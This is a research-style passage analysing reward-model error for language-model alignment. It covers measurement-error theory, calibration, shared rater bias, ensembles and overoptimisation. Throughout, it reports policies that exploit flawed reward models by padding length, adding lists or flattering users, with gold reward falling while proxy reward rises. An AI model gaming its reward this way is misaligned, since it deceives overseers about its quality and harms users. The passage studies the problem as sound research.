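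The fitted score difference can even have the wrong sign. Suppose answer 1's advice is one point better than answer 2's for 90% of users and 20 points worse for the other 10%, and each user judges by their own interests. Answer 1 wins about 66% of the comparisons, so its fitted score is higher by 0.65, but it is worse by 1.1 points on average. A comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so a 20-point loss counts as one lost vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that when raters disagree, ideal Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule equivalent to ranking options by their average share of the votes against the others.

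Sometimes no set of scores fits the votes. Suppose judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each rate implies a gap of 1, so the gap between A and C should be 2. But suppose judges prefer A to C only 62% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.5. This could happen if judges notice different things in different pairs. If all three comparisons are equally common, the fitted gap between A and B is 0.5. If nobody compares A with C, the fitted gap between A and B is 1. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) concludes that the fitted reward is a compression of people's considered values that depends on which pairs judges compare, rather than a noisy copy of those values.

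The method of collecting pairs can also set the scale of the fitted scores. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* analyses a method in which engineers sample N answers, take the best as the preferred answer, and draw the rejected answer independently from the base policy. With error-free judging, the fitted scores rank answers correctly, but their scale depends on N. The gap between the scores of the base policy's best and median answers is (N − 1) log 2, so the same two answers are 2.1 apart when N = 4 and 10.4 apart when N = 16.

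Disagreement among judges shrinks the gaps between learned rewards. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each response has an average reward and a spread around it. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all preference probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the rewards. They add two yes-or-no labels that record whether a response passes a low and a high quality threshold, and prove that these labels determine the scale. For example, if a response passes a threshold of −1 with probability 84% and a threshold of 1 with probability 50%, its average is 1 and its spread is 2. In their experiments the threshold labels came from another reward model or from language-model judges, so the accuracy of the scale depends on the accuracy of those sources.

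Training on ratings avoids the problem because the average rating is already on the raters' scale of value. Engineers can also combine training on ratings with training on preferences. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that reducing the squared error of individual scores also limits the errors in predicted preferences.

### When raters share a bias

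More data removes random noise but not a mistake that raters have in common. Let L be the average true value given the model's information, so that V = L + B, and let G be a shared bias towards some feature the model can detect, such as length. The ideal score is then U = L + G. Since B is uncorrelated with anything the model can use,

Cov(U − V, U) = Var(G) + Cov(G, L),

Cov(U − V, V) = Cov(G, L) − Var(B).

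Berkson error requires the first covariance to be zero, and classical error requires the second to be. Either would be zero only by coincidence, so the error from a shared bias normally fits neither model.

Suppose half of the answers are long, and raters give long answers half a point too much and short ones half a point too little. Let the true value be L + B and the score be L plus the raters' bias, where L and B are independent of each other and of length. L is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and B has mean 0 and variance 0.5. The error, score minus true value, then has a covariance of 0.25 with the score and −0.5 with the true value. About 95% of the answers that score 3 are long, and the average true value of all answers with that score is 2.55. The average overrating at any score is at most half a point, because the bias is never larger than that. If raters kept rewarding every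 extra paragraph, training could raise the score much further without adding value.

Whether G is an error depends on how the designers define V. If they define it as what raters prefer on average, raters can't share a bias, and whatever value they place on flattery on average counts toward V.

Evidence of a bias towards length is mixed. In the preference data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Some of that difference may reflect quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight preference for length. It also cites a study in which two methods of removing the effect lowered the reward model's accuracy. Failures more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

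The direction of the bias varies too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, whose answers can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong. An older reward model scored verbose answers higher, while some of the best current ones scored them lower.

The evidence on flattery is similarly mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of data from the AI company Anthropic in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how best-of-n and KL-penalised training can shift a policy towards flattery. But agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers from three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim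 was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The bias seems to be concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, so a single correction for agreeableness would probably do harm in others.

Language-model judges can be biased. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) warns that treating a judge's labels as human labels can move the fitted reward away from what people want, and that checking the judge's calibration is not enough to prevent this.

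### A best guess can look like a bias

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Each feature had 100 pairs, with three human judgements per pair. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. The features had a mean correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and −0.12 with human preferences.

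The training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. But if raters simply liked these features, the people in the test should have liked them too, and on average those people slightly disliked them.

A reward model could also favor jargon because it predicts quality optimally. Suppose it can't check technical claims, and answers with more jargon are slightly better on average in the training data because experts tend to write them. The best prediction then scores jargon slightly higher, which is correct on average in that population. But jargon no longer indicates quality when an answer is rewritten to add jargon without adding knowledge, so a reward model whose error is perfectly Berkson on its training population would fail the same test. The result is good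 evidence that reward models will overrate a policy that learns to use jargon, but weak evidence that the original labels were biased.

People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time. The reward models chose it less often than that, and language-model judges chose it more often, about 75–85% of the time.

### Scores that are too spread out or too compressed

The premise that training reaches the lowest-loss solution can fail in opposite ways. Suppose a model can distinguish many kinds of answer, whose average true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The training data contain four ratings for each kind, each differing from the kind's average true value by independent normal noise with variance 1. If the model memorises this data, it scores each kind at the average of its four ratings, which has an error variance of 0.25. Regularisation, which discourages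 a network from fitting its data too closely, can pull these scores towards zero.

| | Score as a multiple of the average rating | Standard deviation of scores | Expected true value at a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised ratings | 1 | 1.12 | 0.8 |
| Best regularisation | 0.8 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Too much regularisation | 0.4 | 0.45 | 2 |

When a reward model memorises its training labels, its scores include label noise, which acts like classical error and makes high scores too high. Too much regularisation makes high scores too low. All three models rank the kinds of answer in the same order, so best-of-n would select the same kind with any of them.

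Bradley–Terry training tends to spread scores too widely. For a pair that the model ranks correctly, the loss is 0.127 at a score gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Once a network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss, though it adds no information. If the network then ranks only 80% of new pairs correctly, regardless of the gap, a gap of 4 is too large because it implies 98% confidence. The gap that implies 80% confidence is log 4, or 1.39.

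In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) observed this growth during training. The overall size of the final layer's weights hardly changed, while the differences between the network's internal summaries of preferred and rejected answers kept growing. Hong and colleagues added a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero, which restrains extreme scores. The penalised models agreed better with a gold reward model on new prompts and on responses from new language models. Rescaling the scores alone can't change their ranking, so the penalty must also have changed what the networks learned.

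Very large gaps also occur where the model is wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that when a standard Bradley–Terry model ranked a benchmark pair incorrectly, the gap averaged 3.8, which implies 98% confidence in the worse answer, and some gaps were as large as 20. A model trained on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better", had an average gap of 0.5 on its errors and none above 2.5, although part of this difference may be due to the units.

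Training on majority votes can widen the gaps further. If 70% of judges prefer an answer, the right gap is 0.85. Three random judges give that answer a majority 78% of the time, so a model trained on their majority votes learns a gap of 1.29. As the panel grows, the majority almost always prefers the same answer, and the gap that best fits its votes grows without limit.

Fang and colleagues compared a model trained on the full split of votes with one trained on majority votes. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. On one benchmark of human preferences, the model trained on the full split scored 0.267 and the one trained on majority votes scored 0.285. Both picked the preferred answer about 60% of the time, so their predictions were somewhat informative, but their probabilities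 were so extreme that a constant 50% would have scored better. The benchmark differs from the training data, so overfitting may not be the only cause.

Some of this miscalibration is easy to correct. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a multiplier and an offset for the score gap on half of a benchmark. On the other half, the resulting confidence differed from actual accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average.

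In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) converted reward models' scores for four candidate answers into probabilities that each was the best. More accurate models were usually better calibrated, but ranking the models by accuracy and by calibration gave different orders, especially for mathematics and for prompts with precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in these areas because a small mistake can ruin an answer. All these tests concern preference probabilities or the choice of the best answer, so even a perfect result would not show whether the reward values themselves are calibrated.

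### When the responses change

Even a model that reaches the best solution is calibrated only for the population it was trained on, as in the earlier example with short and long answers.

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole, have a further difficulty because the true value of a partial solution depends on the policy that finishes it. A weaker language model is less likely to finish the same partial solution correctly. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compares process reward models' scores with the true probability that a language model will finish the solution correctly. The scores were mostly too high, and the errors grew when weaker language models wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. Recalibration brought the average error close to zero for each model and dataset, but the average error at a particular score could still differ from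 zero.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that one such model recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. They attribute this to imbalanced training data (73.1% of the steps in one widely used dataset are correct) together with a loss that treats each step separately.

A model can still be calibrated when its labels are unbalanced, however. A model with no information would score every step 0.731, which is perfectly calibrated on that dataset, and would accept every incorrect step. Looking only at incorrect steps means grouping by true value, and under Berkson error, scores in that group should be too high.

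The imbalance does make scores too high when designers use the model on harder problems. Suppose the model is calibrated on data with 73.1% correct steps and then used where only 40% are correct. If correct and incorrect steps each look the same as before, the odds that a step with a given score is correct fall by a factor of about 4, so a score of 0.8 means a probability of about 50%. Agrawal and colleagues instead train on matched pairs of correct and incorrect steps, which reduced the share of incorrect steps that the model accepted from 69% to 47%. This should help designers who search for good solutions, but such training determines only the differences between scores, so the scores alone no longer give the probability that a step is correct.

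### Which parts of the argument survive

Training pushes a reward model's scores towards a best guess. If the model has plenty of data, random label noise is no reason to expect classical error in its scores. How closely the error in the best guess resembles Berkson error depends mainly on the labels.

| Labels | What the ideal score equals | Is m(u) = u for the ideal score? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | Probability of a "correct" label | Yes, if the labels are accurate |
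| Ratings | Average rating | Yes, if raters are right on average |
| Comparisons | Log-odds of winning, plus a constant for each prompt | Usually not, even with unbiased judges |

The argument is strongest for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, where a designer can largely rule out shared bias. Agnihotri and Kapoor, for example, calibrated a reward model on labelled mathematics answers. Even for such tasks, the designer has to test for overfitting and recalibrate when the responses change.

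With comparison data, the argument supports calibrated preference probabilities rather than calibrated values. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-n if votes and average values rank the answers in the same order. They may not when one answer is usually slightly better but occasionally disastrous. A designer who needs to know what value a score of 4 represents has to collect some ratings or other trusted labels on the scale of V.

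## Reward models with both kinds of error

Training pushes a reward model's score towards a best guess, whose error is roughly of the Berkson kind. But finite data and random training also leave noise in the score, and that noise behaves like classical error. The mixed model has room for both:

V = L + B, U = L + C,

where L is the part of the true value that the score can track, B and C each average zero, and L, B and C are independent. The error U − V is C − B.

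For a reward model, B is value that the score cannot reflect. If an answer gives a slightly wrong date that no rater would notice, nothing in the training labels would lower its score. C is noise from a particular training run. A second reward model trained from a different random starting point on a fresh sample of labels would have the same L but a different C.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, because each model's zero point is arbitrary. But different zero points can't explain a result in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). On two tasks, reward models that differed only in their random seeds, including the pretraining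 seed, usually picked different answers from the same 16.

### Precedents in epidemiology and economics

The uranium miners' exposure table has the same structure. If L is the true average exposure for a job, the table gives L + C and an individual miner's exposure is L + B. Rehms and colleagues trace both errors to how the table was made. Average radon concentrations came from many measurements, which leaves some classical error. For years and mines without measurements, the table uses figures from elsewhere, which adds Berkson error.

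Economic statistics provide a closer parallel to a trained reward model. Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, treats an official estimate as the expected true value given the agency's data, plus noise. The noise is C. "Lack of signal error" is Nalewaik's name for what the agency's data miss, which is B. The variances are related by

Var(U) = Var(V) − Var(B) + Var(C),

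so an estimate can vary either more or less than the truth. Classical error allows only the first. Early estimates of US economic growth vary less than the revised figures, which draw on better data, so the classical model can't describe them.

Nalewaik also compared gross domestic product with gross domestic income, two estimates of the same quantity from different data. The correlation between their quarterly growth rates fell from 0.93 before 1984 to 0.68 afterwards. If neither estimate contains noise, any variation that appears in only one of them is real variation that the other misses. On that assumption, measured GDP growth captured at most 70% of the variance in true growth after 1984. Nalewaik calls the assumption extreme, but allowing for some noise lowered the limit further, to 64%. Two reward models can likewise disagree because one is noisy or because one detects something the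 other misses.

### The two slopes

Since L, B and C are independent, Cov(U, V) = Cov(L + C, L + B) = Var(L). Dividing by each variance in turn gives

slope of V on U = Var(L) / (Var(L) + Var(C)),

slope of U on V = Var(L) / (Var(L) + Var(B)).

If all the variables are normally distributed, these slopes describe the average true value at every score and the average score at every true value. With Var(L) = 1, Var(B) = 1 and Var(C) = 0.25, the slopes are 0.8 and 0.5. If all the variables average zero, responses that score 4 have an average true value of 3.2, while responses with a true value of 4 have an average score of 2. The correlation between score and true value is the square root of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.63.

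Setting one of the variances to zero gives the simpler models.

| | Var(L) | Var(B) | Var(C) | Slope of V on U | Slope of U on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure classical error | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Mixed error | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Pure Berkson error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score unrelated to value | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the case that the classical model can't represent.

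For a given L, the first slope depends only on C and the second only on B. A designer who wants to know how much to discount a high score needs the first slope, but that slope does not measure how much value the score misses.

### Only the tail of C can defeat selection

B is independent of both L and C, so it averages zero at every score. The calibration curve is therefore

m(u) = E[L | L + C = u],

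which is the classical curve with L in place of V. The heavy-tail theorem carries over in the same way, so selecting for extreme scores gains almost nothing if C is heavy-tailed and L has a sufficiently lighter tail.

A heavy tail in B does not affect the calibration curve, provided B has a mean, and it cannot keep selection by score from failing. It might give the true value V a heavier tail than C, and the theorem would then no longer apply to V itself. But the exceptionally valuable responses would be valuable because of B, so selecting by score would not pick them out.

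### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the designer combines, usually by averaging. If the members have the same L and independent noise, averaging J of them reduces the noise variance from Var(C) to Var(C)/J. B stays the same because every member leaves out the same part of the value. The table continues the normal example.

| | One model | Average of four | Average of very many |
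|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of V on U | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Slope of U on V | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between score and true value | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Average score of the best of 64 | 2.62 | 2.42 | 2.34 |
| Average true value of the best of 64 | 2.10 | 2.27 | 2.34 |

Averaging four models cuts the winner's overrating from 0.52 to 0.14, but raises its true value by less than 9%. A flawless reward model would pick a response with a true value of 3.31. Most of the shortfall comes from B, which averaging more models cannot reduce.

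Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found a similar imbalance in real scores. They had five judges score 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the five judges' scores made the selected answer correct 2.8 percentage points more often than using one judge did on average. It also reduced the overstatement of the selected answer's quality by 0.107, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. Several more elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the plain average at finding correct answers. However, the language model that wrote the answers was weak, and for 59% of the problems none of the 32 answers was correct.

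In the normal example with a fixed KL penalty β, averaging reward models reduces the best policy's divergence from the base policy without changing its gain in true value. The best penalised policy raises the average true value by Var(L)/β, which doesn't depend on C, and its divergence is Var(U)/(2β²). At β = 1, the gain is 1 with either one model or an average of four, but the divergence is 0.63 nats with one model and 0.53 with four.

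Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a more general result for bounded rewards. As the number of averaged models n grows, the true reward of the best penalised policy approaches what a perfect reward model would achieve, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The proof assumes that each model's score for every response is right on average over training runs, which in the mixed model means that B is zero. If B is not zero, the policy's true reward approaches only what a perfect measure of L would achieve.

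The ceiling of 0.71 also depends on all members tracking the same part of the value. Suppose that value is the sum of accuracy and clarity, which are independent with variance 1, and that one reward model scores accuracy perfectly while another scores clarity perfectly. Each has a correlation of 0.71 with the true value, and their average has a correlation of 1. But the average is half the true value, so a response that scores 2 has a true value of 4. Combining models that track different parts of the value can therefore greatly improve selection, but the scores may still need recalibration.

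### The experiments of 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported the first systematic tests of these ensembles for language models. Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in random seed. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

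When used to select from up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of reward models improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The mixed model predicts a larger gain with noisy labels, because they increase the classical error C and leave more error for averaging to remove.

With noisy labels, however, selecting by the plain average still made the gold reward fall eventually. Two more cautious rules prevented the fall, one by using the lowest of the five scores and the other by subtracting a penalty for disagreement. This suggests that the harmful errors affected only some members, since the cautious rules wouldn't have corrected an error common to all five. Independent normal noise with the same variance for every response wouldn't have caused a fall, so C probably had a heavy tail or was much larger for some responses.

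Averaging scores gives only weak protection against heavy-tailed errors. For Student t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, the average of five scores has a very large error about 25 times less often than a single score, but the probability of such an error falls at the same rate as the error size grows. If the lowest of the five scores is used instead, it is far too high only when all five are.

The disagreement penalty also made a difference in reinforcement learning. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy against the average score with noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold, as if the policy were moving towards responses that some members overrated. With the disagreement penalty, it grew by about 20%. Both cautious rules still needed a small KL penalty to stop the gold reward from falling. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which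 noticeably reduced performance.

Disagreement among ensemble members can also be used to estimate how noisy each score is. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, the worst of which has a noisy score that happens to be the highest. Over 1,000 simulated sets of scores, a policy that ignored the noise was 39% likely to do worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that accounted for it. Some of this difference may come from changing the policy less, since their method restricts changes most where scores are noisy.

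Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences to study how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each one. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the summary of a Reddit post selected by best-of-n above one from the starting model.

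| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Ensemble members with the same pretraining apparently share some of their noise, and members with the same training data can too. Suppose that in the normal example, 0.15 of the noise variance of 0.25 comes from the data and 0.10 from the random seed. Averaging four models trained on that data then raises the slope of V on U from 0.80 to 0.85, whereas it would rise to 0.94 if their noise were independent.

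Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less, a single network with three output layers, which performed about as well as three separate reward models. The comparison used plain reinforcement learning and a synthetic gold reward, so it doesn't test whether output layers that share a network also share mistakes about human preferences.

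### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found such mistakes even among models with different pretraining. When they trained an assistant against an ensemble, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, while training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers. In each case, the members of the ensemble all scored the changed outputs higher.

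The mixed model leaves this kind of error out. A shared bias G is not part of B, because the reward models respond to it, and it is not part of C, because it doesn't change from one training run to the next. It needs a third term:

U = L + G + C.

Rater bias is one source of G. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a second source, which is that all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction when a policy writes responses unlike the training data. If G is independent of the other terms and has a variance of 0.25, the slope of V on U is 0.67 for one model and 0.76 for an average of four. The slope cannot exceed 0.8, however many members the ensemble has.

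Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to detect such a bias from the members' scores alone. If five reward models all add half a point for lists, their scores are the same as they would be if lists were really worth half a point more. Low disagreement is therefore a sign of low noise, but not of accuracy.

Comparing the scores with trusted labels does reveal shared error, but its cause may remain unclear. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language-model judges from seven developers on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. The nine were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more with the same average correlation could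 not raise that number above 2.6.

A low effective number of judges doesn't prove that they share a bias, because missing information also makes their errors correlate. In the normal example without G, every model's error includes the same −B, so any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8 and four models count as only 1.2 independent ones. Averaging the four models' scores still removes most of the overrating. Noise in the trusted labels also makes judges' measured errors correlate, since it enters all of them. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four of their judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, but they measured errors against another learned judge. Two candidates for that reference judge had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

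Kohli's data contain signs of a real shared bias. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in the main test, and about half of those mistakes came from answering "contradiction" too readily, although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of items. A judge that merely lacked information should favour common answers over rare ones.

Shared bias matters more when a policy trains against the scores, because the policy can learn to produce whatever all the ensemble's members overrate. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model trained on school mathematics with rewards from an ensemble of evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. Later, accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, which had also happened with a single evaluator.

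## Telling the two apart in data

Economists have a well-established way to tell classical from Berkson error. A statistical office publishes an early estimate of national output within weeks, then revises it for years as better data arrive. The early estimate could be a noisy measurement of the final figure (classical error) or a good forecast of it (Berkson error). Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, tested which fits US data.

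### News or noise

If the early estimate is a noisy reading, revising it removes noise. High early estimates then tend to come down, so the revision (final figure minus early estimate) correlates negatively with the early estimate and is uncorrelated with the final figure. If the early estimate is an efficient forecast, the revision adds news nobody could have predicted, so it is uncorrelated with the early estimate and correlates positively with the final figure.

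The variance of growth should also rise after revision if the initial figures are forecasts, because a forecast varies less than the quantity it predicts. It should fall if the initial figures contain noise that revision removes.

Mankiw and Shapiro applied these tests to the growth of gross national product in the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. The table compares the estimate published 75 days after each quarter with the final figure. Neither is adjusted for inflation.

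| | Noisy reading | Efficient forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of revision with early estimate | Negative | 0 | 0.24 |
| Correlation of revision with final figure | 0 | Positive | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation of growth after revision | Lower | Higher | Rose from 4.9 to 5.7 points |

With only 28 quarters, a correlation of 0.24 is too small to distinguish from zero, while 0.55 is clearly positive. All three results fit an efficient forecast. Most other revisions gave similar results, although the evidence was weaker for inflation-adjusted growth.

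An efficient forecast can still be far off. If the estimate published 15 days after a quarter showed no real growth, there was about a 20% chance that the final figure would show growth or decline of more than 2.8% a year.

Mankiw and Shapiro also checked whether other information available at the time could predict the revisions. An efficient forecast already uses such information, so nothing known in advance should correlate with its error. Interest rates and stock returns had no detectable relation to the revisions, although a weak relation could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

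Early figures for the US money stock, by contrast, looked like noisy readings. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the difference may come from how each agency works. At the agency that estimates output, staff meet to adjust the figures before publishing them. The Federal Reserve may be reluctant to use its judgment to adjust money stock figures because it controls the money supply as well as measuring it.

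### The same tests for a reward model

To run these tests on a reward model, a designer uses it to score a few thousand responses and obtains a gold reward for each. The score U replaces the early estimate, and the gold reward V replaces the final figure. Under Berkson error, V − U is uncorrelated with U, and under classical error, it is uncorrelated with V.

The designer can also check other information by testing whether V − U correlates with length, lists or any other feature of the response. A reward model that systematically overrates long answers fails this check even if its errors average zero at every score, so the check is stricter than a test for Berkson error.

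Noise in the gold reward affects the two main tests differently. Suppose the gold reward is V + N, where N is noise independent of everything else. The covariance of the measured error with the score is

Cov(U − V − N, U) = Cov(U − V, U),

so the test for Berkson error still works. A designer can even use a single human rating per response, as long as the ratings are right on average. But the covariance with the gold reward is

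Cov(U − V − N, V + N) = Cov(U − V, V) − Var(N),

which is negative even when the reward model's error is perfectly classical. Noisy gold rewards can therefore lead a designer to reject the classical model wrongly. If the gold reward and the score share a bias, neither test can detect it.

### Scores without a unit

Output estimates and final figures are both in percentage points, but most reward model scores have no fixed unit. Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, and those gaps are in log-odds rather than units of value. This undermines the correlation and variance tests, because a designer can change their results by multiplying the scores by a constant.

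For the ten invented responses A to J, the error correlates with both the score and the true value. If we multiply each score's distance from the average by 0.71, the error becomes uncorrelated with the score, as under Berkson error. If we multiply it by 1.4 instead, the error becomes uncorrelated with the true value, as under classical error. Two such multipliers exist whenever score and true value have a positive correlation below 1:

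- Cov(U, V) / Var(U) makes the error uncorrelated with the score.
- Var(V) / Cov(U, V) makes it uncorrelated with the true value.

This problem doesn't arise for some reward models. Suppose V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the score is an estimated probability of correctness. Under classical error, the scores of correct answers would have the same distribution as those of incorrect answers, shifted up by 1. Since every score lies between 0 and 1, this is possible only if all incorrect answers score 0 and all correct ones score 1. An imperfect reward model of this type therefore can't have classical error, and the designer only needs to check whether m(u) = u.

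Even without knowing the score's unit, a designer can get some evidence from plots of averages if the score is a linear function of a score on the scale of V. Plotting the average true value against the score gives a straight line under Berkson error, and plotting the average score against the true value gives one under classical error. With the classical Laplace error in the earlier table, for example, the average true value levels off at 1.41 as the score rises, while the average score keeps rising linearly with the true value.

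This comparison fails when the score and the true value are jointly normal, because both lines are then straight. A theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved independently in the 1950s implies that this is the only serious exception. If one choice of unit makes the error fully independent of the score and another makes it fully independent of the true value, then the score and the true value must be jointly normal or perfectly correlated.

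Real gold rewards may be non-normal enough to help tell the two kinds of error apart. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side. However, Bradley–Terry training can stretch some parts of the scale more than others, which would bend both lines.

### What no change of scale can hide

If the scale could be stretched in any way that preserves the order of the scores, the value of m(u) at a given score is uninformative, but the designer can still see whether m(u) rises or falls from one score to the next.

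m(u) always rises under Berkson error. By Gui and colleagues' theorem, it never falls under classical error if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors. A fall in m(u) therefore rules out Berkson error and the most familiar kinds of light-tailed classical error.

A fall in true value as the score rises doesn't rule out every light-tailed error. Suppose true values are 0 or 1, and the error is −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability whatever the true value. Responses worth 0 then score −1.5 or 1.5, and responses worth 1 score −0.5 or 2.5. As the score rises, the true value goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and then to 1 again, even though the error is classical and its size is always 1.5.

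If the top-scoring responses are worse than the average response, the error must depend on the true value, because independent error cannot cause this, however heavy its tail.

| Pattern in the data | Berkson error | Classical, normal or Laplace | Classical, any other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| m(u) rises throughout | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| m(u) falls somewhere | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
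| Top scorers are worse than average | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The mixed model can't produce the last pattern either. Its noise C is independent of the trackable value L, and the missing value B has no effect on the ranking.

### Gold reward under heavy selection

The fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed in 2022 was early evidence about the shape of m(u). Their gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. Because the labels contained no random noise, the errors of the reward models trained on them can't have come from careless raters.

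Gao and colleagues measured selection by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n, d is about 1.8 when n is 64 and about 3.2 when n is 60,000. The average gold reward, starting from 0, closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their gold reward peaked later and higher.

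The pattern can be irregular for a single question, as in one of their examples, where the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The smooth parabola appears only in the average over many questions. The example also shows a weakness of the gold model, which rated the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge.

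In an appendix, Gao and colleagues derived the effect of independent noise, assuming that true values were normally distributed and that the noise was either normal or confined to a very narrow range. They obtained the shrinkage formula exactly in the first case and approximately in the second. The formula predicts that gold reward keeps rising with the score. Because gold reward fell instead, they concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or something else was going wrong. They thought the main cause was that reward models fail on responses unlike their training data.

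For best-of-n, however, the population of responses never changes, so average gold reward must fall somewhere as responses to the same question rank higher. This rules out Berkson error and normal or Laplace classical error for these reward models, but not heavy-tailed classical error, which can produce a peak.

The fitted parabola would also rule that out if it held under strong enough selection. It crosses zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak, and beyond that point the selected responses would be worse than average. This is an extrapolation, and the parabola may not hold that far.

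The size of the gap between score and gold reward is harder to interpret than the fall. Gao and colleagues suggest that the difference between the initial slopes of the two curves measures the effect of independent noise. But they rescaled each reward model's scores to match the gold model's preference probabilities as closely as possible. This rescaling moves any score towards Berkson error, so it partly determines the size of the gap.

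### A larger experiment with the same problem

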